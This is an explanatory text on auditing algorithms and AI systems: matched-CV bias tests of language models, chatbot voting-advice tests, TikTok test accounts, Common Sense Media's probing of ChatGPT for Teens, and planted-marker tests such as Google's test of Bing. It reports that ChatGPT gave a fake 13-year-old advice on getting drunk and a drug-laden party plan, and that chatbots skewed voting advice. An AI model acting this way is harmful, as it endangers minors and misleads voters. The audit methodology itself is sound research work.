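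### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a problem that better names cannot solve. An employer who reads a CV also has to guess at qualities that aren't on it, such as reliability. Suppose employers believe that this unseen quality has the same average in two groups but varies more in group B, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 1 in group A, measured in the same units as the quality shown on the CV. If employers call people back according to the chance that their total quality clears a bar, identical CVs from the two groups can get different callback rates.

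| Visible quality of the CV | Group A | Group B | What the audit appears to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the bar | 2.3% | 9.1% | Bias towards B |
| At the bar | 50.0% | 50.0% | No bias |
| 2 units above the bar | 97.7% | 90.9% | Bias towards A |

An applicant with a weak CV can meet the employer's standard only by having a lot of unseen quality, and more people have that much in the group whose unseen quality varies more. An applicant with a strong CV can fall short only through a serious unseen flaw, which is also more common in that group. Two careful auditors, one using weak CVs and the other strong ones, would therefore find opposite biases, even though the employer holds no grudge against either group.

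David Neumark, another economist, showed in 2012 how to correct for this by sending CVs of varying quality. In the simplest version, the pass rate is

Φ((x − c − d) / σ)

where x is the visible quality of the CV, c is the bar, d is any penalty the employer attaches to the group, σ is the group's spread, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose group B really does face a penalty of half a unit.

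| Visible quality of the CV | A passes | A in standard deviations | B passes | B in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the bar | 2.3% | −2.00 | 4.8% | −1.67 |
| 1 unit below the bar | 15.9% | −1.00 | 15.9% | −1.00 |

Judging by the raw pass rates, employers seem to favour B or treat the groups alike. But one extra unit of visible quality moves group A by 1 standard deviation and group B by 0.67, so B's spread is 1.5 times as large as A's. Multiplying B's figures by 1.5 gives −2.5 and −1.5. Both are half a unit below A's, so the correction recovers the half-unit penalty against B.

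The correction assumes that employers value an extra unit of visible quality equally in both groups. If employers take a degree less seriously when a Black applicant holds it, that discount shows up in the formula as a wider spread. An auditor who varies several qualifications can check whether they all imply the same ratio of spreads. The method also needs a lot of data, because it relies on the ratio of two slopes, each with its own margin of error.

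Generalising from CVs of one quality to an overall preference can also mislead when auditing software that receives only the CV and does not anticipate an interview. If changing the name changes the software's decision, the name caused the change, but that was also true of the employers in the first table, who treated identical CVs differently. A model trained to predict which applicants will do well at interview could learn that one group's results vary more. It would then score that group's weak CVs higher and its strong CVs lower. The auditor can check for this by sending weak, middling and strong CVs and reporting the gap for each. Neumark's correction is needed only to separate a penalty from a difference in spread.

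Software may also create such differences itself. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examines models that summarise CVs for a later stage to assess. Across nearly a million summaries, changing the name left the facts largely the same but slightly shifted the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. When another language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could move a decision in either direction. The average gap between names in such a pipeline could therefore be close to zero even when names still decide individual cases.

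The objection applies in full at the stages handled by people, because a recruiter who sees a score beside a CV still guesses at what the CV leaves out. Invented candidates can't attend interviews, so a CV audit ends before anyone finds out whether those guesses were right.

### Real documents and borderline cases

The easiest way to make matched pairs is to write a template with a blank in it. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) criticises this approach, arguing that templates allow controlled comparisons but often resemble real use too little to reveal much about a deployed system. Real CVs have typos, odd layouts and unexplained gaps. They also contain details about the real applicant, so an auditor who changes the name has to check for any that contradict the new one, such as a women's football team on what is now a man's CV.

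Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 synthetic profiles for each kind of decision, which they acknowledge is a narrow base for general conclusions. Their models shortlisted 56% of the job applications. The profiles could have been close calls, but seven profiles that always pass and five that always fail, whatever the applicant's name, would produce about the same rate.

Close calls matter because a small bias is most likely to change decisions there. In the model above, a penalty of 0.1 units on a group with a spread of 1 lowers the pass rate from 50% to 46% for CVs at the bar. For CVs 2 units below the bar, the same penalty lowers it from 2.3% to 1.8%, a drop about one-eighth as large. An auditor can look for the bar by first sending a series of CVs graded from weak to strong, then put most of the pairs near the point where decisions start to change.

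The test then measures the gap among borderline applicants. If they make up 10% of real applicants and face a 4-point gap, while everyone else faces a 0.5-point gap, the overall gap is about 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.85 points. To calculate this, the auditor needs to know the mix of real applicants, which outsiders rarely know.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next input

Hartmann and colleagues automated the choice of inputs with an algorithm called BAFA. Where Zhou and colleagues used adaptive testing to expose a weakness, BAFA estimates a gap across a whole pool of real documents. The gap is a difference in AUC. For hate-speech detection, AUC is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.80 for comments about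 another, the gap is 0.10. The algorithm works like this:

1. Send a small starting sample that covers both groups, and record the system's scores.
2. Train two small stand-in models that reproduce those scores to within a set tolerance. Push one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Treat the range between the two as the uncertainty about the true gap. If it is narrow enough, stop and report the midpoint.
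4. Otherwise, find the unsent documents on which the stand-ins disagree most, send those, and return to step 2.

The chosen documents are unusual by design, so a simple average over them would be skewed. BAFA limits this bias by using the known make-up of the pool. Here is the average number of queries it needed, compared with stratified sampling, which picks documents at random within each group.

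| System under test | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini is the more realistic case, and its gap between men's and women's biographies was only about 0.02 to 0.045. That is below the target error of 0.05, so an auditor could have met the target by guessing a gap of zero without sending any queries. BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

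The researchers could tell when the error had fallen below the target because they already knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the range in step 3. That range contained the true value more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, whose design differs more from the stand-ins'. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. BAFA also needs numerical scores and a pool of documents with known correct labels, and a job applicant who gets only a yes or no has neither.

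### Why CV audits of language models disagree

A field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, published in 2022, provides the human comparison. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues report that white names had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points in callbacks after allowing for employer and occupation.

Gao and colleagues modelled their test of language models on that experiment and selected job postings to match its mix of companies. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in favour of white names was slightly larger than the employers' gap. The newer models did not share this preference or GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men, which was 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most but showed no significant gap on race, so the absence of a gap on one trait is weak evidence about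 another.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

| Study | Who decided | Outcome | Difference between Black and white names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kline, Rose and Walters | Large US employers | Callback | 1.6 points in favour of white names |
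| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes or no | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 newer models | Yes or no | From no significant gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Yes or no on job applications | 0.2 points in favour of white names, not significant |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Rating of job applications from 1 to 5 | 0.047 rating points in favour of Black names, not significant after correction |

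The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. After GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model had a gap that Gao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Age can't explain all of it, because Qwen3.5-397B appeared in both studies. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the first, but was one of the five models whose combined gap was close to zero in the second. The two studies used different names, profiles and prompts, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Vohra and Ravikiran make the same complaint about earlier audits. Some found that models favoured minority applicants and others that models penalised them, even when the audits all judged one candidate at a time.

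The format of the question may also affect the results. In a 2026 study of charitable aid by Lukk, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and didn't find it. They found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a position, about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking when both are measured in standard deviations. Their title is based partly on this comparison, but the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. Auditors should still shuffle the order of candidates.

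A more realistic setting could matter too. In Lukk's study, the disparities grew several times larger when the comparison was less obvious. To test this in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed the names among candidates of varying quality, which also makes an audit harder to recognise. With extra data, the gap between Black and white candidates was 0.008 of a position, and they could rule out a penalty as large as 0.067, the biggest in the charity study. They could not rule out a penalty of that size for loans or triage. They also had the models return decisions through function calls, the structured commands that other software can act on, and again found no significant gap.

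Neither study gave the models much of the context a company would supply. Gao and colleagues' prompt included the company, job title, location and date of the posting, but no list of requirements and no limit on how many people to interview. An instruction to take only the top tenth of applicants would raise the standard for every CV, and the Heckman and Siegelman example shows that a higher standard alone can change the size of a gap or reverse it. An audit that uses bare profiles therefore doesn't show what the same model will do under an employer's own instructions.

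### Tests with a known right answer

CV audits compare two inputs because nobody knows what score a particular CV deserves. When the auditor knows the right answer, a single input can reveal a mistake, as a single visit can in mystery shopping. The Dutch data protection authority used this approach shortly before the October 2025 general election to test whether chatbots give reliable voting advice.

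Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots' voting advice using constructed voter profiles. The authority built the profiles from political statements in two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, so that each profile matched the positions of a particular party. It then asked the chatbots for the three most suitable parties for each profile and checked whether the advice fitted the party behind it. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025) identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and reports 200 profiles per party.

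Chatbots given profiles of political views recommended the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA as their first choice more than 56% of the time, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended some other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties' views.

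Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56% with opinion polls, which gave the two parties 20% and 16% of the vote. That comparison makes the chatbots look better than they were, because the profiles were not a sample of Dutch voters. If each of the 15 parties in parliament had the same number of profiles, perfect advice would have put one of these two first in 2 out of 15 cases, or 13%.

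A matched-pair test could easily have missed the problem. A chatbot that recommends the PVV to every right-leaning voter gives men and women the same answer, so it would pass a test for sex bias even though it recommends the wrong party to many of those voters.

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, also came up surprisingly often, so the amount written about a party may not fully explain how often chatbots recommend it. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, suggested that chatbots may fail to distinguish parties with similar views. If so, some errors may be near misses, since a profile based on one party can fit a similar party almost as well.

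How much an error means depends on where the right answer comes from. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 real German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change. They compared its advice with a formula that scores each party j:

score of party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on it according to a survey of experts, and wᵢ is how much the voter cares about it. The best party is the one with the score closest to zero. Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the formula, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5% under the formula.

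These disagreements aren't necessarily mistakes by Gemini. Suppose a voter cares only about immigration and stands at 9 on a scale from 1 to 11, where higher numbers mean tighter restrictions. If the experts put a conservative party at 8 and a far-right party at 10.5, the conservatives are closer to the voter, but the far-right party is closer if the conservatives are at 7 in Gemini's training data. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that such a difference may explain some of the extra recommendations for the AfD.

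The Dutch profiles that matched a party exactly avoid this difficulty. Their distance from that party is zero on every statement, so no choice of weights can make another party a better fit. Those cases are the most convincing part of the Dutch test, but they are the least like real voters, who seldom agree with a party about everything. The German voters were real, but Gemini received their views as rows of numbers in files of 20 voters each. Someone asking a chatbot for advice is more likely to start with a complaint, such as one about their rent.

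## Using test accounts with a built-up history

A chatbot that remembers past conversations may give different voting advice to someone who complained about their rent last week than to someone who has just signed up. Video apps and online shops can also tailor what they show to a person's likes and purchases. The output depends on the account's history as well as the input, so a single question from a new account shows only how the system treats new users.

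Sending the same input twice doesn't solve the problem, because the first copy becomes part of the history behind the second. An outsider also may not know which parts of the history affect the system's response. For example, in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a review by an American group that assesses media for families, testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts from teenagers' accounts and saw only two reminders to take a break, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. No reminder appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seemed to depend on the length of a chat, not on the total time spent in the app.

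To test such a system, auditors build up a history on their test accounts before they measure anything.

### Building the history

A full test has six steps:

1. Create the accounts at about the same time, in the same place and on the same kind of device.
2. Assign the profiles at random. A coin toss might decide which of two accounts belongs to a 16-year-old and which to a 21-year-old.
3. Build each history with a script that makes the same searches, watches the same kinds of video or asks the same questions for a fixed number of days.
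4. Freeze the history by stopping all activity that could add to it.
5. Give every account the same input at the same moment and record the output.
6. Compare accounts with different histories, and also compare twin accounts, which had the same profile and history.

Twin accounts show how much feeds vary between users with the same age and history, just as identical inputs show how much scores vary in a CV test. If two 16-year-olds with the same history see feeds that differ as much as a 16-year-old's and a 21-year-old's, the auditor has no evidence that age affects the feed.

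Freezing an account's history is the hardest step, because reading a feed or asking a question also adds to it. To limit this, an auditor can keep the measurement short or use each account only once. If the auditor instead lets the accounts keep reacting to what they see, the test measures what a person who kept behaving that way would end up seeing. Two accounts that differed only in age on the first day may then have quite different histories by the tenth.

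### AdFisher and the permutation test

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) introduced AdFisher, a tool that automated much of this procedure. AdFisher started many fresh browsers, randomly assigned them to groups, and had each group visit certain websites or choose certain options in Google's advert settings. It then collected the adverts Google showed them. In the best-known experiment, browsers with the gender set to female saw fewer adverts related to highly paid jobs than browsers with it set to male. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers had caused the difference.

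AdFisher used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain such gaps. In an invented example, an auditor randomly gives four accounts a man's profile and four a woman's. Each account loads 100 pages, and the auditor counts the pages that carry an advert for executive jobs.

| Profile | Pages with the advert, by account | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 14, 11, 9, 6 | 40 |
| Woman | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 16 |

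If the profile makes no difference, the account that saw the advert 14 times would have seen it 14 times with a woman's profile too. The labels are then arbitrary, and the auditor can calculate the totals for every other way of assigning them. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight accounts are the men. Only two give the men a total of 40 or more: the actual assignment, and the one that swaps the account with 6 views for the account with 7. Two others give the women an equally large lead. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057, which is just above the usual threshold for significance.

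If the auditor had instead compared page views, 40 out of 400 with 16 out of 400, the same data would have given z = 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.0009. That calculation treats the 800 page views as independent observations, but the auditor made only eight random assignments. If an advertiser happened to start targeting one account on the first day, that account would keep receiving the advert, whatever its profile. Loading more pages would give a more precise estimate of how often the account receives the advert, but wouldn't show whether its profile was the cause.

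With one account in each group, there are only two ways to assign the labels, however many pages the accounts view, so the test can't produce a statistically significant result. With three accounts in each group, there are 20 ways, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. When accounts come in pairs, the auditor swaps the labels within each pair and needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05 (2/64, or 0.03). For large audits, a computer tries a random sample of the possible assignments.

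### Adverts shown to teenagers on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from showing profiling-based adverts to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used test accounts to check whether TikTok complies.

Researchers created four pairs of accounts. In each pair, one account had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. All the accounts used a desktop browser and German IP addresses, and only the date of birth indicated age.

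On the first day, a script searched for videos on the account's topic, watched them to the end, liked them and saved them. It stopped after 25 relevant videos or after considering 51. Then, for ten days in December 2025, the two accounts in each pair scrolled through TikTok's main feed at the same time for an hour a day. They kept liking videos on their topic and skipped everything else, so their histories kept changing during the test.

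A vision model sorted the adverts into three types, using three frames from each video. Bought adverts are those that someone pays TikTok to show, and TikTok labels them automatically. The other two types are promotions posted by brands on their own accounts or by creators, often for pay. One type carries a label that the poster has switched on, and the other has no label. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and the model's choice of type matched one researcher's in 90.3% of cases and the other's in 88.5%. The model was less accurate on the politics pair, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes, so the researchers dropped that pair. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, and the model classed 1,346 of them as adverts.

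| Account | Videos | Bought adverts | Labelled promotions | Unlabelled promotions | Promotions matching the account's interest | Promotions on that topic seen by the other accounts of the same age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 21 | 8 | 140 | 91.9% | 5.6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 8 | 232 | 64.2% | 3.7% |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | 0 | 1 | 44 | 88.9% | 5.2% |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 10 | 223 | 91.8% | 24.6% |
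| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 7 | 5 | 39 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 20 | 73 | 88.2% | 0.8% |

Solarova and colleagues concluded that TikTok's bought adverts comply with the ban, because they found no consistent sign that the adverts shown to minors matched their interests. But the three minors saw only 28 bought adverts between them, too few to show whether TikTok profiles minors. Three of the gaming minor's seven adverts were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The researchers found this gap significant at the 0.05 level but considered the numbers too small to rely on. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

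The results for promotions are much clearer. The minors saw 237 promotions, of which 223 had no label and 217 matched the account's interest. For each minor, the share of promotions that matched was 84 to 93 percentage points higher than the share on that topic in the other minors' feeds. For bought adverts shown to adults, which the law allows TikTok to target, the equivalent gap was 10 to 16 points.

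That comparison mixes two differences, age and type of advert. Promotions shown to adults also followed their interests closely, with gaps of 60 to 87 points, so most of the contrast comes from the type of advert. The figures also don't show that TikTok singles out promotions for targeting. An account that likes only gaming videos will get a feed full of them, and any promotions among them will tend to be about games. Comparing the promotions with the ordinary videos in the same feed would show whether TikTok targets promotions more closely.

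The legal argument doesn't depend on the answer. The DSA counts something as an advert only if the platform is paid specifically to promote it. When a cosmetics company pays a creator to praise a lipstick, TikTok doesn't receive the money, so the ban on profiling minors doesn't apply, even if TikTok recommends the video to a 16-year-old because she likes make-up. Other EU rules forbid hidden marketing, but according to Solarova and colleagues, none specifically requires platforms to prevent this kind of delivery. They propose defining adverts by commercial purpose, as older EU advertising law does, and extending the ban on profiling minors to match. They also propose requiring platforms to find and label undisclosed promotions themselves.

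The study's significance tests use adverts, not accounts, as the unit of analysis. With three pairs there are only eight ways to swap the ages, so an account-level test of the difference between minors and adults could not produce a two-sided p-value below 0.25. The beauty pair also went against the general pattern, with the minor seeing more bought adverts than the adult. The effect of interests is more convincing despite the small number of accounts, because three blank accounts would be unlikely to each end up with around 90% of promotions on their own topic by luck. Running two accounts with the same age and interest would have shown how much their feeds differ.

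### Whether ChatGPT protects teenagers as promised

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, on 18 August 2026. A parent who links their account to their child's can get an alert if the child discusses suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Common Sense Media tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It used accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17 and some registered to 19-year-olds.

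The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, to find out what triggers an alert. They played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers mentioned the danger explicitly within the first few messages. They compared these accounts with two others they had used for long runs of mental-health prompts.

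| Accounts | Use | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One crisis conversation each, up to an hour long | None |
| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for crisis help | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| Another 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for crisis help | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

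Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. It added that a teenager with months of ordinary homework questions might be no better protected than one with a new account, but it did not test an account with that kind of history.

OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It later added this to its help page. The testers checked and found that only some of their new accounts had been linked that long, but they stood by their interpretation. The accounts past three hours are still evidence against OpenAI, but the others can't be used to tell whether an account's history matters. Alerts about eating disorders also went live only on 10 September, so earlier conversations on that subject could not have triggered one.

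Random assignment would separate these explanations. An auditor could link 30 accounts and wait a day, then give ten of them three weeks of homework questions, ten three weeks of worrying conversations, and ten no history. All 30 would then have the same crisis conversation on the same day.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate." That timing could explain the missing alerts but not what ChatGPT told the teenagers. The report also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates.

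Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23% after. The share suggesting a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource barely changed, from 77% to 74%, and the share urging the teenager to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause these changes.

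According to Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed hotline information appearing more often to under-18s during the period. That could be true alongside the test's results, in which hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The overall trend among real users depends on how often they ask about each topic, which a fixed list of prompts can't measure.

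The testers also checked whether ChatGPT would notice a child using an adult's account. On several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime. The seven-day test was therefore too short to show that the switch never happens, but it did show that a 13-year-old could use the adult version for a week.

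Some of the dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting the word "@study" from a message. Common Sense Media counted this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried the flexibility was intentional, so more testing can't settle the disagreement.

Testers have posed as teenagers to examine chatbots before. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes a fake 13-year-old who asked how to get drunk quickly. ChatGPT answered, and soon afterwards supplied a party plan that included illegal drugs. The exchange shows that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, but to find out whether the date of birth had any effect, testers would have to ask the same questions from a matching account with an adult's date of birth.

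Companies also test their rivals' systems this way. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026), drawing on a *WIRED* investigation, reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project created fake under-18 accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round, finished in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. Meta called such testing a responsible industry practice. The three rivals had not known about the testing, which their terms of service forbid.

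### How closely test accounts resemble real users

Test accounts are usually new, unlike many real accounts. Solarova and colleagues recommend using longer-established accounts in future, because TikTok adjusts its recommendations over time. A platform may also treat a new account with caution or identify it as fake.

Scripted accounts behave more consistently than real users. Each TikTok account had one interest and liked nearly every relevant video, whereas a real 16-year-old might watch make-up tutorials, football and her friends' jokes, and like almost none of them. The scripted accounts' interests would be unusually easy for TikTok to infer, so the 92% match for beauty promotions could be much lower for most teenagers.

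The auditor chooses an account's behaviour but can't see what the system infers from it. The system might classify an account meant to represent a fitness enthusiast as a dieter or a young man. The platform's own explanations for what it recommends may not help. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

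Personalisation can also drift in unplanned ways. The script for the politics pair covered politics in general, but the accounts ended up with satire and Pakistani disputes. Another pair running the same script might have ended up with different topics, which is a further reason to run several twins. Platforms also change their recommendation systems, so a result from December may not hold by the spring.

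Auditors can check how much these weaknesses matter by comparing the test accounts' records with volunteers' records of what the platform showed them. If 40% of the promotions in the volunteers' feeds match the user's main interest, compared with 90% for test accounts, the script exaggerates the targeting. The auditor can then adjust the script, for example by adding interests and liking fewer videos, until the two sets of feeds look similar. The volunteers may not be typical users either, but their records come from ordinary use.

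Another approach is to give test accounts the histories of real people, as Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did with automated accounts on YouTube. Some accounts copied everything a real user had watched, while others copied only the early part and then followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the rule-following accounts watched less partisan videos than the real users had, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material. An audit that used only rule-following accounts would have underestimated how much partisan video those people saw, because much of it came from their own choices.

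## Planting traceable content to see where it ends up

In the tests described so far, the auditor sends an input to a system and checks that system's response. A traceable marker may turn up somewhere else, such as in another company's product or in a model that did not exist when the auditor planted it. Mapmakers used this idea long before the web by adding fake streets to their maps. A rival's map that showed the same fake street was almost certainly a copy.

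The auditor makes unique content available through only one route, as in the earlier example of an e-mail address given to only one company. If the content appears in the output and no other route existed, it must have come through that one.

Making unique content is fairly easy. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten lower-case letters, so nobody else is likely to choose the same one by accident. But software that cleans up web pages may remove a random string as gibberish. An invented fact, such as that a nonexistent café opens at 8 a.m., is more likely to survive, but a chatbot that gives that time may just be guessing.

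Ruling out other routes is harder. Suppose an auditor puts a marker on a web page that only one search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages for it) is allowed to read, and the marker turns up in a chatbot's answer. This suggests that the chatbot uses that search engine's results, but there are other possible explanations. The auditor probably opened the page in a browser to check it, and a browser extension may have passed the text on. The auditor may also have revealed part of the answer in the question to the chatbot.

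Three checks help to rule out such explanations:

- Access logs, the web server's record of who requested which page and when, show whether anyone besides the crawler fetched the page. Visitors can call themselves anything, so the auditor also has to check that the network address belongs to the search engine.
- A second marker can test another route. To find out whether the browser is leaking, the auditor opens a page with a different marker in the same browser and blocks every crawler from it. If that marker reaches the chatbot too, the first one is no longer good evidence about the search engine.
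- A control marker, which the auditor creates and stores in the same way but never puts online, should not appear anywhere. If it does, either the auditor's own files are leaking or the method for recognising a marker is too loose.

### Google's test of Bing

In 2010 Google began to suspect that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was copying its results. The fullest account is Search Engine Land's *Google*, which is based on a briefing by the company. One clue was the search term "torsoraphy", a misspelling of "tarsorrhaphy", an eyelid operation. Google corrected the spelling and listed Wikipedia's page on the operation first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. In October, Google also noticed that Bing's top ten results overlapped with its own more than before. That was weaker evidence, because two good search engines will often agree.

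Google made up about 100 search terms that nobody would be expected to type, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, most returned nothing on Google or Bing, and a few returned a handful of poor matches. Google then wrote code that put a real but unrelated web page at the top of its own results for each term. From 17 December, about 20 Google engineers searched for the terms on laptops at home and clicked on the top results. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with Suggested Sites and the Bing toolbar switched on, both of which could send browsing data to Microsoft.

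By 31 December, some of the planted pages had started to appear on Bing for the same terms. Google counted seven to nine matches out of about 100, depending on when it checked, and did not know why the other tests had failed. Even seven matches are too many to be a coincidence, since only Google's code connected the terms with the pages.

Microsoft largely confirmed the route. Stefan Weitz, Bing's director, told Search Engine Land that opt-in programs such as the toolbar supplied data on what people clicked, one of many signals Bing used to rank pages. He called the experiment a hack to confuse those signals. AFP's *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat* (2011) quotes his colleague Harry Shum calling it "a spy-novelesque stunt". eWeek's *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results* reports that Shum called the matches outliers and said browsing data was one of more than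 1,000 signals and features.

So the two companies mostly disagreed about whether this counted as copying, and the test couldn't settle that because Google had planted every marker on its own results pages. The engineers could also have searched another site, such as a library's, for nonsense terms and clicked on unrelated pages there. If Bing had picked up those pairs of terms and pages too, it would have been learning from its users' clicks across the web, including on Google. The charge of copying would have been stronger if Bing had picked up only the pairs from Google.

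The test also doesn't show which feature sent the data, because the engineers had both switched on. Google could have divided the terms into four groups of 25 and tested one group with both features on, one with neither, and one with each feature alone. But at a success rate of about 8%, a group of 25 has a 12% chance of producing no matches even if its features do send data, so Google would have needed more terms.

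The success rate is also weak evidence of how much Bing relied on Google for ordinary searches. Bing had almost no other evidence about which page suited "hiybbprqag", so a few clicks could determine the result. As Search Engine Land pointed out, Bing would have many other signals for a popular search.

### Reddit's test post

In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and summarises what it finds. It also sued SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which it accuses of scraping Google's results in bulk. In its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit alleges that it created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not accessible anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, according to Reddit, Perplexity produced the post's contents in answer to queries. Reddit compares the post to a marked banknote and concludes that Perplexity,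 the other defendants or both must have taken it from Google's results pages.

IPWatchdog's *Reddit Dubs Perplexity AI and Data Scraping Companies ‘Would-Be Bank Robbers’* (2025) reports that Perplexity has said publicly that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions but does not train AI models on them. That could be true whether or not Reddit is right, because the test concerns how Perplexity got the text, not how it used it.

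In a court filing the following March, Perplexity (2026) argued that the post was a single instance and that Reddit's account of how the text reached Perplexity was speculation. It added that even if the text came from scraped Google results, this would not show that Perplexity had scraped them or bypassed any protection.

The number of instances matters less than Perplexity suggests. If the post contained a long random string, a single appearance would rule out coincidence. But Reddit's description of the test quotes neither the post nor the answer, and Perplexity's filing refers only to text "similar to" the post. If the post was ordinary prose, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how similar the text was.

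Perplexity's objection about the route the text took is stronger. The speed of the leak makes it less likely that somebody copied the post to another website first, but Reddit's description mentions neither access logs nor a second post that Google couldn't reach. Logs could show whether Perplexity had fetched the post directly from Reddit. A second post could show whether Reddit's testers were leaking the text, perhaps through their browsers or questions.

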